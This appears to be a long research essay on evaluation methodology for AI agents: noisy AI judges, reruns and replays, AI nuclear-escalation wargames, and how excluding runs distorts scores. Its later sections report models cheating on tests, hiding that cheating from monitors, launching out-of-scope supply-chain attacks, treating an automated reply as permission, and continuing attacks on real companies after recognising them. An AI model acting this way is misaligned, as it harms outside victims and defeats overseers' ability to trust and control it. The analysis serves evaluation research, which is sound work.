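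Rulings that look surprising probably change more often than one in seven. In its first free run, Opus 5 passed 280 actions and failed 98. With a noise floor of 15.9 per cent, a second run changes about 60 outcomes. Since the same judge made both sets of rulings, about 30 successes (11 per cent) should become failures and about 30 failures (31 per cent) should become successes. The judge is therefore more likely to reverse the rarer outcome, even if it was no more likely to be wrong about it. Organisers who send back rare outcomes will often see the judge change its answer, and may conclude that their suspicions were correct.

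The choice of which rulings to send back then turns noise into bias:

| Which rulings the organisers send back once | Expected successes out of 378 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all of them | 280 | 74% |
| Only the successes | 250 | 66% |
| Only the failures | 310 | 82% |

The players, the dice and the judge are the same in all these rows. The effect is the same as selective discarding, except that the organisers replace results instead of removing them.

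The panel gave little indication of which of its rulings were doubtful. Epstein expected its members to disagree more about actions on which the panel's outcome differed from the rulebook's, but the correlation was only 0.02. He also let members answer "not sure", which he defined as confidence below 0.4. The lowest confidence any member reported in 1,511 rulings was 0.56, so a policy of sending back only the uncertain rulings would have sent back none.

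Organisers can instead ask the judge about a disputed action 20 times, with identical inputs. If the judge allows it 19 times, the ruling reflects a consistent view, which may still be wrong. If the judge allows it 11 times, the ruling is close to a coin toss. To avoid bias, organisers should retest every ruling, or a set they chose before seeing any results. A simpler method is to have several calls vote on every action from the start. To correct a ruling, organisers need something the judge lacked or overlooked, such as a rule, a correct speed or test data on the missile.

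Epstein proposes that every AI-judged evaluation publish an "adjudication statement". It would describe the method of adjudication, the exact AI and its settings, the rubric, how far different judges agree, and how much of the score depends on the judge. It would also report any human audit, the number of rulings behind each conclusion, and the noise floor. Most evaluators already have the records for this, except for the noise floor, which requires one repeat run. Epstein's own statement has gaps, since he did not record the version identifiers or temperature settings of his judges. (Temperature controls how random a model's output is.)

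The statement covers retries after technical failures but not rulings that organisers rejected because they disliked the result. It would be more useful if it also listed every ruling they sent back, with the original answer, the reason for rejecting it and the replacement.

### Judges that err towards leniency

Checking only one kind of ruling is easier to justify when the errors mostly go one way and the checker has a firmer basis for correcting them than a second opinion from the same judge. *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of errors that mostly go one way. It tested whether 22 AI models would demand a dice roll when the rules required one. In Call of Cthulhu, a horror role-playing game, players must roll when an action is uncertain and failure would matter.

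The 5,376 test cases included 4,608 that required a roll and 768 routine actions that did not. AI models wrote the cases, and people experienced in the game reviewed them. On average, the judges waived 9.26 per cent of the required rolls but demanded an unnecessary roll in only 0.08 per cent of the routine cases. A reviewer who checked only the waived rolls would therefore find nearly all the errors. To keep the review fair, the reviewer would have to check every waived roll against the rules and the facts of the scene, whichever side benefited.

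The routine actions carried no risk, so they were probably easier to judge than the borderline cases that cause disputes in a wargame. The average also depends heavily on which model wrote the cases. Judges failed on 17 per cent of those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 2.1 per cent of those written by GPT-5.4. The study is good evidence that AI judges can be lenient, but it doesn't establish how lenient they would be in another game.

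The wording of a move had a large effect. Each situation came in four versions:

| How the player described the action | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 3.6% |
| Leaving out the risks | 6.8% |
| Claiming expertise | 9.6% |
| Plausible but irrelevant reasoning | 17.1% |

The last style includes claims such as "the rough bricks make this wall easy to climb". GPT-5.4 failed on 43 per cent of these cases. Its overall failure rate was 18.2 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model. Newer models were not consistently better, though GPT-5.5 improved considerably on GPT-5.4.

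In a contest between AI agents, a judge with this weakness would reward persuasive orders, and evaluators could mistake the resulting wins for strategic skill. Overriding only the wins that look implausible would miss the less obvious ones. Organisers could instead rewrite every order in plain language before the judge sees it, and check whether the results change. Chen and colleagues did not test this in a wargame, but their comparison of wordings suggests it would help.

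### Running the same agent again

When organisers rerun a contest from the same starting position, the agents as well as the adjudicators may behave differently. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this variation in agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. It tested three models with two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

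The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. One agent's scores still ranged from 19.8 to 25.2 per cent with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Rounding differences in the hardware and software that run a model can change one word, and everything the agent writes afterwards depends on that word.

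In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (words or parts of words), then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and produced a faulty repair, while in the second it searched more widely and solved the problem. On an expense-claim task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that use office software, the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

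A rerun that ends differently is weak evidence that anything was wrong with the first run. Organisers who keep rerunning until they like the result can greatly improve their chances of getting one they like. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4 per cent of problems on an average attempt, 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5 per cent in all five. If the agent had had the same 34.4 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved 88 per cent at least once in five attempts. The actual gain was smaller because some problems were too hard for the agent however often it tried. Calculations that assume equal chances can overstate the effect of reruns.

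Changes outside the model add to the variation. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) points out that an agent's tools may read data that has changed since the first run, and that retries can alter the number of steps. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which a frozen environment or set rules answer the calls. Recorded answers are not enough if the agent makes a call that wasn't in the first run. A recorded opponent would have the same limitation in a wargame, because Blue's old orders may make no sense once Red's boats have gone somewhere else.

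### Is the saved position really the same?

Rewinding to the disputed turn should remove some of this variation if the saved position is complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 positions in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each position five times and continued with a fixed program instead of an AI model.

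The five copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 positions when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved files had left out how far the simulator had got in its sequence of random numbers. Restoring that too made every copy match the original. Organisers who only compare copies with one another could therefore miss an error that all the copies share, so they also need to compare a copy with the original run. The final grades never changed in this experiment. It used no AI model, so it cannot show how an agent would have reacted to the differences.

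Comparing the visible results may not be enough either. Liu and Lu (*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, 2026) replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday phone and web apps. With the declared settings, 42 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random number generator before every step, 68 matched. Most of the additional mismatches under the declared settings were harmless differences in messages about when a login expired. An AI agent might still have reacted to these differences, but the replay couldn't show this because it ran fixed code.

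In one less harmless case, two reconstructions passed every check but behaved differently when the researchers ran the same short program on both. The program logged out of an account and then tried to use an earlier login. One reconstruction accepted the login and the other refused it, because they had stored different login details that the checks did not cover. A saved wargame could similarly have every ship in the right place but omit something that matters two turns later.

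### A placebo for rewinds

Even from a fully restored position, an agent may do better or worse the second time by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this when they test whether an AI can repair another agent's failed run by changing a single action. They restore the run to the point before that action, check that every earlier observation matches exactly, then make the change and let the original agent continue five times. For comparison, they also run five continuations from the same point with the agent's original action. They credit the repair only with the difference between the two success rates.

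When organisers correct something and rewind, they could also run replays without the correction for comparison. If Blue's fleet survives in 60 per cent of replays with Red's missile range corrected and 50 per cent without, the correction accounts for the difference of ten percentage points. Organisers would learn very little from a single corrected replay in which the fleet survives.

The placebo also shows how often the original result was unstable. Canale and Soulis replayed 143 runs five times each and kept only those whose result nearly always repeated. They dropped 16 of 78 failures and 24 of 65 successes. They had already selected failures that recurred when the agent started afresh, which may explain why they dropped a smaller share of failures. This screening suits their purpose because they need stable failures to repair, but in a contest meant to measure a win rate it would be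 selective discarding. In these runs, it lowers the share of successes from 45 to 40 per cent.

*RippleCP* (2026) runs a coding agent with and without a saved checkpoint to measure whether the checkpoint helps it recover from a failure. Because the agent behaves randomly, one comparison can show that the checkpoint helps while another shows that it hurts. The protocol repeats the unstable comparisons and keeps every result, including contradictory ones.

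## Repeated AI wargames: is nuclear escalation an artefact or a finding?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but AI models have used them so often in simulated crises between nuclear powers that an organiser might suspect the simulation is the cause. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play 21 such crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), he reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games.

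Only one of the 21 games had no nuclear use. In that game, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Excluding the other 20 games would hide the escalation without explaining it. Replaying the game with one part changed would be more useful, because it would show whether the models still escalate.

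### Payne's 21 games

Payne matched GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games, and each model also played one game against itself. The models led two fictional states loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had more nuclear weapons, and the other had a larger army.

Every turn had three phases. A model first assessed the situation, its opponent's credibility and its own judgement. It then forecast the opponent's next move. Finally, it announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides chose at the same time, so neither could respond to a move until the next turn.

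They chose from 30 actions, adapted from the "escalation ladder" of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn. Eight were withdrawals or concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, and the rest ranged from diplomatic protests to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a value that the models could not see, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. A formula then moved territory towards the side whose action had the higher value, and a lead of five points won the game.

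Each model played 14 games. The table gives the share in which it reached each level:

| Model | Tactical use (450 or more) | Strategic threat (850 or more) | Strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side made a strategic threat, such as threatening to destroy the enemy's cities, in 76 per cent of games. No model chose any of the eight concessions in 329 turns.

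### What the 95 per cent counts

A game counts towards the 95 per cent if either side crosses the threshold once, and the two sides had about 31 chances between them in an average game. Six of the 30 actions have a value of 450 or more. If both players picked actions at random, at least one would cross the threshold within 12 turns in more than 99 per cent of games.

The models were more restrained than that on any single turn. In a table of how opponents responded to nuclear use, Payne counts 28 moves at this level before the last turn of a game. Even if both sides had made another such move on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70 out of 658 decisions, or 11 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for random choice. The rate per game matters more if a single nuclear strike is a disaster, but the rate per decision is a better measure of how readily a model uses nuclear weapons.

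The ladder also ranks a threat to destroy cities above a tactical strike. If Payne counted every action worth 450 or more as tactical use, as his definition implies, a game with such a threat but no strike would count towards the 95 per cent. He mentions three strategic threats that came before anyone had crossed the tactical threshold. Those games may have gone on to include a real strike, so the effect on that figure could be small or zero. Payne has published his code and results, so other researchers can check.

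### Accidents and unfinished games

Payne built random accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action worth 125 or more (the nuclear options begin at 125), there was a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance that the simulation would raise it by one to three rungs, depending on how high the assessed risk of miscalculation was. Only the model whose action was raised learned that the escalation was accidental. There were 46 accidents across 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that one was unintended.

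Players reached strategic nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and an expanded nuclear campaign in another, and accidents escalated both to strategic nuclear war. Payne explains this in the main text, but several of his footnotes describe GPT-5.2 as having chosen strategic nuclear war. He does not say whether the 95 per cent includes games in which a player crossed the tactical threshold because of an accident.

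Excluding every game with an accident would leave only three. It would also discard games selectively, because only a player that had already chosen a nuclear option could have an accident. Playing the same match-ups with accidents switched off would show how much accidents contributed to escalation, including through their effect on opponents that mistook them for deliberate attacks.

Payne's treatment of unfinished games is sound. In 86 per cent of games, one side won outright. In the rest, he awarded the win to whichever side was ahead when time ran out. If he had dropped those games as inconclusive, he would have excluded the only game without tactical nuclear use, and the rate of such use would have risen to 100 per cent.

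Payne gives no rule for games that failed for technical reasons, such as an unusable answer from a model. He also appears to have run games outside the 21. One footnote quotes turn 40 of a crisis that had a 15-turn limit in the final tournament, and a passage on comebacks describes twelve games as 35 per cent, which implies a total of about 34. He mentions early rounds in which he did not enforce deadlines, so the extra games probably came from an earlier version of the design. Nothing suggests that he dropped them because of how they ended, but he does not say how many there were or why he left them out.

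### League and Dawson's three variants

Others reported escalation before Payne. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models act as national leaders. All five escalated, but violent and nuclear actions were rare, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts.

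League and Dawson, who work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, therefore expected escalation when they set up a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. They carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red, one of the two states, new tactical nuclear weapons. The players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third variant, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

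Each variant had "just a few runs". If that means three, a variant with no nuclear use in any run could still have a true rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. But if the true rate were 95 per cent, as in Payne's games, three runs in a row without nuclear use would happen only about once in 8,000 attempts. Even this small sample is therefore decent evidence that the first two variants have lower rates of nuclear use than Payne's game. Their designs differ from his in at least two ways, because Payne specified the players' goals and also gave them a menu. League and Dawson say they do not know which difference mattered.

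Comparing their second and third variants is more informative, because the players wrote their own moves in both. If more runs confirm the result, nuclear escalation does not require a menu of moves.

### Objectives

League and Dawson suspect that the objectives cause the escalation. Payne's games give this some support. He made one state the aggressor in every game, and in a scenario about a feared first strike he told both sides that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another game, Claude's stated reasons to press its advantage were its role as aggressor and the instruction that the opportunity might not come again. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but these closely match the prompt.

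GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. It crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and story. In a simpler repeated game, *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that a fixed end point shifted conflict towards both sides escalating at once, which suggests that a deadline matters on its own. Wording also affected escalation in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), where framing a dispute over Greenland around coercion raised the rate of escalatory actions across eight models from 10.7 to 28.6 per cent.

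Objectives cannot fully explain the escalation, because models behaved differently in the same scenario. In a scenario that tested alliance credibility, a game between Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat and ended after 16 turns, while GPT-5.2's game against itself was peaceful. Claude escalated about as far without a deadline as with one.

### Training text

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, suggest that models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy analyse threats and resolve, while far fewer describe how to end a nuclear war or live with a defeat. Governments also overstate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and express their doubts in private meetings that never become training text. Panda and Reddie offer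 this as a plausible explanation and have not tested it.

A model's training is the same in every variant, so training alone cannot explain why Red used nuclear weapons only after receiving an objective. It might, however, explain why a model told to win turns first to nuclear coercion.

Panda and Reddie also credit Payne with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers during training, makes models more prone to escalate. Payne suggests something closer to the opposite, that this training made GPT-5.2 more restrained until a deadline overcame the restraint.

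### The menu and the adjudicator

A menu could encourage escalation just by listing it. Ten of Payne's 30 options involve nuclear weapons, so a player who would never have thought of a "nuclear demonstration" is offered one every turn. Menus also leave out compromises that players might invent, such as sharing the disputed territory. But Payne's menu did include a ceasefire proposal and seven other concessions, and the models ignored them.

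The models may have ignored them because of the formula Payne used to decide results. Conceding meant choosing a low value, which lost territory if the opponent chose a higher one. Another rule made the first nuclear strike especially valuable, because a strategic threat counted as only 350, rather than its full 850, until one side had crossed the tactical threshold. Suppose Red threatens Blue's cities while Blue wages all-out conventional war, worth 100. Red's lead is 250 before any nuclear strike and 750 after one, so the strike roughly triples the territory Red gains, leaving aside the formula's other adjustments.

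Payne wanted this rule to preserve the difference between threatening nuclear war and fighting one. Nuclear combat did wear down both sides' forces, but territory decided the winner. The models were never given the values, but they received the result of every turn and could learn which moves worked.

Payne's games had no AI adjudicator, so one cannot have caused his result, but one could cause a similar result in other games. Suppose Blue sends a patrol to the border, and an AI adjudicator reports that it killed twenty of Red's soldiers. Red retaliates, and both players look aggressive in the log, although the adjudicator invented the deaths. Noise of the kind Epstein measured would push some rulings towards violence and others away from it. If the adjudicator consistently favoured dramatic consequences, it would push every game the same way, and running more games would not remove the bias.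 Neither Payne nor League and Dawson tested this possible mechanism.

### Runs that would separate the explanations

When two features could each explain the escalation, organisers can change one and keep the other. If the escalation stops, the changed feature was necessary for it. If it continues, the feature they kept is the more likely cause.

| Explanations to separate | Keep | Change |
|---|---|---|
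| Objectives and menu | Red's objective | Let the players write their own moves |
| Objectives and adjudicator | Red's objective | Stop awarding territory for the more extreme move |
| Objectives and training text | Red's objective | Use a copy of the model with extra training on how wars end |
| Menu and adjudicator | The menu | Have a human umpire decide the results |
| Menu and training text | The menu | Use the retrained copy, with no set objective |
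| Adjudicator and training text | The adjudicator | Use the retrained copy for the players only |

The causes may also work together. If Red escalates only when it has both a set goal and a menu of moves, removing either one will stop the escalation, and organisers who try only one change will attribute the escalation entirely to that feature. League and Dawson propose an experiment that avoids this problem for two of the four explanations. They would run one fixed version of one model in one scenario under all four combinations, with goals either set or self-chosen and moves either picked from a menu or written freely.

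They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. With 300, each combination would get 75, enough to measure the difference between two combinations to within about 16 percentage points. That is more than precise enough if one combination almost never leads to nuclear use and the other almost always does. Until somebody runs the experiment, the most likely explanation is probably that the objective and the scoring push players to escalate, and the choice of model affects how far they go.

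### What repetition can settle

Repeating a game shows how stable a behaviour is within that design. Payne's tournament has little such repetition. Its seven scenarios and six pairings, counting self-play, allowed 42 combinations, but Payne ran only 21 games. He accepts that this is too few for robust statistical confidence in all his findings.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises with three models in three regions, or ten for each model and region if they were divided evenly. It measured attacks on civilian targets, not nuclear use, so its figures cannot confirm or refute Payne's. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Repeated runs let an analyst check whether a gap like this is larger than the variation between one model's own games, though ten runs would be too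 few to rule out rarer behaviour.

Drinkall also found that the models accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. His average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. His simulation includes a "world model" with its own prompt, alongside the models that play the nations, so either the players or the events they were responding to may have become harsher. Replaying the late turns with a different world model might distinguish between these explanations, while another 90 runs of the same design would only measure the rise more precisely.

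League and Dawson compare repetition to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. In a set of Napoleonic wargames, they saw the AI playing France invade Russia in 1812 whatever was happening in the game. Repeating one of those games would have made the invasion look like a firm strategic preference. They had to change the situation to see that the model was reproducing the historical record.

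It is also hard to tell whether any of these games resembles a real nuclear crisis, because there is very little to check them against. Payne points out that the long record of nuclear restraint may be misleading, because every crisis between great powers since 1945 happened to end without nuclear use. An umpire who rejects his results as unrealistic is relying on that record. League and Dawson suggest comparing AI players with mathematically optimal play, historical crises and human players. The human comparison is probably the most useful, but people in a wargame also know that no real city is at risk.

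## Runs excluded from current AI evaluations

Excluding runs can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026). These figures come from a suite of software tasks with no opponent, so they apply to simulated battles only by analogy.

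### One model, three time horizons

METR reports a "50 per cent time horizon". A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model can run for two hours, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. To find the horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, records which ones it completes, and fits a curve of this form:

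chance of success = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>]

Here *t* is the time a person would need for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *β* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

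| How METR treats the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

An invented example shows why the gap is so wide. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. With *β* fixed at 0.5, those rates correspond to horizons of about 3, 16 and 87 hours. How those four runs are counted changes the horizon by a factor of about 30, because the curve is shallow and a small change in its height moves the 50 per cent point a long way.

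Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the task as asked, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have managed without one. Counting it as success shows how often the model got a pass by any means, which is a poor guide to work where there is no hidden answer to find. Discarding the runs assumes that the model would have solved those tasks as often as others of the same length. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the estimate will be too high.

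The 71-hour figure's position between the other two is not evidence that it is accurate. For a simple success rate, discarding the disputed runs always gives a result within the range set by the other two methods. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in the suite are meant to take 16 hours or more.

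METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. METR sensibly let these prior expectations inform its overall judgement without using them to pick one figure and hide the others. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not alter its conclusions.

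Repairing the tasks and rerunning every model on them would probably give a better estimate than any of the three treatments. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so clearer instructions might lead to fewer disputed runs.

### When the monitor misses a run

The choice usually matters less for a plain success rate. The UK government's AI Security Institute looked for attempted cheating in tests in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Every model it examined tried to cheat in at least some runs. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1 per cent of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

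Suppose that a model cheats in 12.6 per cent of its runs, that the cheating always works, and that it solves half of the rest. Its score is 43.7 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent if evaluators discard those runs and 56.3 per cent if cheating counts as success. The range of about 13 percentage points is large enough to reverse a close ranking but much smaller than the spread in METR's horizons.

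Evaluators can only apply these treatments to cheating they detect. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a language model monitor that reads the full record of a model's reasoning and actions. AISI treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. Asking the models was less reliable, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. A successful run with undetected cheating counts as an honest success, so a model that hides its cheating better will score higher.

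AISI staff read transcripts by hand to check for cheating before publishing any capability result, and to the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating remains in the published figures. The post does not say whether they score the cheating runs they catch as failures or exclude them from the total, and METR's result shows why readers need to know this.

One of AISI's runs contained both a simulator fault and an important finding. AISI had accidentally misconfigured a task so that nobody could solve it. A model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. The run is useless as a measure of skill because the task was impossible, but it is much better evidence of what the model does when honest methods fail. Deleting it as a broken test would have discarded what AISI calls a "stand-out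 case".

### Out-of-scope attacks as the result

In September 2026, AISI published an evaluation in which leaving the assigned task was the behaviour it wanted to count. It gave models a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated environment and recorded whether they attacked software projects that had nothing to do with the challenge. Such an attack is called a supply-chain attack, because it reaches its victims through software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results:

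| Model | Runs with a completed out-of-scope attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

An evaluator interested only in hacking skill could have called these runs invalid because the model had stopped working on the assigned problem. Excluding them all would have reduced all three rates to zero and made the models look equally well behaved.

Runs that are kept can still be hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The 29.2 per cent figure may therefore partly reflect how the model interprets a vague answer. AISI tested a related explanation by changing the instructions to limit the model to a list of local systems,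 but the model still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Another replay with a plain "no" as the reply would help show how much the ambiguity contributed.

The choice of scenarios also means that the 29.2 per cent rate does not measure how often this behaviour occurs in ordinary use. According to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's own report, most scenarios began with a summary of earlier work, like those an agent receives when a long task exceeds its memory. Such summaries had played a part in a real incident at AISI that July, so these scenarios were a reasonable place to look for a repeat of the behaviour. AISI had also switched off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of it.

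AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation. A model that detects the simulation may behave differently, and the direction of the change is hard to predict. It might behave better because it infers that someone may be watching, or attack more freely because it infers that nobody can get hurt.

### Simulated targets that were real

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that some targets its models had attacked in supposedly closed simulations belonged to real organisations. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt had described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

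On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were behind the Hugging Face break-in. Two days later, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching its records for runs in which a model had reached the internet. By the next day, it had found all three incidents. It reviewed 141,006 runs in total, of which six were affected. The earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for about three months.

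The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed either. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

The models reacted differently as evidence accumulated that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in all four it carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
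- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded harmful software to a public registry, from which 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. It had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. One of its reasons was that the system clock gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, later concluded that the company had no connection with the exercise, and stopped.

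In the first case, the network log would have shown that the agent had reached a real company's systems. A reviewer who believes the simulation has no internet access, and who reads that the agent found several hundred rows of production data from a company outside the scenario, would probably assume that the simulation had malfunctioned and drop the run. The simulation did have a fault, but dropping the run without checking the network log would discard the evidence that a real company needed to be told about a break-in.

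Mythos 5 made much the same mistake as this imaginary reviewer. It had correct evidence that the systems were real, but explained that evidence away because it was hard to reconcile with what it had been told. When automated scanners started installing its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

The six runs should not count towards a measure of how well the models solve the intended challenges, though removing them would hardly matter, since they make up about one run in 23,500. Anthropic does not say in its account whether it removed them from any published score. Keeping the transcripts matters far more, because it allowed Anthropic to reconstruct what happened, arrange to give METR access to all of them for an outside review, and promise to publish one in lightly redacted form. An organiser can safely exclude a run from an average without deleting the record of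 it.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment (how well their conduct matches what their developers intend). It is also somewhat encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped. The company stands to benefit from both conclusions, and it acknowledges that three different incidents are not a controlled comparison. The operational failure is well documented, but the Opus 4.7 runs are difficult to attribute to the set-up alone because the model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

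### Replaying an incident in a simulation

AISI went further and replayed its own July incident. The incident began in an exercise that tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately switched on internet access so that the models could download tools as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the models could attack but did not explain what they could do on the open internet. According to OpenAI, AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions during the exercise. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people.

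*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up study, examined that run in detail. To avoid repeating the harm, the researchers disconnected the models from the internet and had a simulator answer their commands using information from the original transcripts. They then built 100 varied scenarios to measure how common such attacks were.

AISI chose the replayed run because something had gone badly wrong in it, so the replay can help explain that run but can't show how often such failures happen. The scenarios can give a rate, though only for situations like the ones the researchers wrote. The replay is also less exact than a restored save file, because once a model issues a command that isn't in the transcript, the simulator has to make up the output.

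### Rewinding a conversation

Evaluators have built rewinds into their tests because simulators that make up their responses make mistakes. In an automated audit, one AI model, the auditor, plays the people and computer systems that another model, the target, deals with. Anthropic's Petri is a publicly available tool for running such audits. The target might open a file that the auditor has made up, then open it again an hour later and find different contents. If the target remarks that the environment looks fake, the rest of the run may show only how it behaves in an obvious test.

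The auditor can return the conversation to an earlier point and give a better answer. The deleted exchange is then no longer in the target's context. AISI gave the auditor more turns than usual in its tests of GPT-6 Astra to allow more chances for such corrections.

Rewinding lets the auditor save a long run that one careless reply would have spoiled, and the target spends less of the evaluation believing that nothing is real. The danger is that rewinds triggered by what the target says depend on how the target behaves. A target that checks its surroundings before acting will find more of the auditor's mistakes than a reckless one, so the auditor will rewind its runs more often.

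The measured attack rate can depend on how far back the auditor rewinds. Suppose a target is careful in half its runs and careless in the other half. It attacks in 10 per cent of its careful runs and 40 per cent of its careless ones, so its true rate is 25 per cent. Only the careful runs uncover a faulty reply. If the auditor replaces just that reply, a careful run stays careful, and the measured rate is still 25 per cent. But if the auditor rewinds to the start, before the target had begun checking anything, half the careful runs will turn out careless the second time. Correcting the fault this way biases the measured rate upward, to 32.5 per cent.

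When auditors rewind a conversation, they should go back no further than the reply that needs correcting. Evaluators should keep the deleted exchanges and publish the number of rewinds for each target model. If one model triggers three times as many rewinds as another, the two may not have faced the same test.

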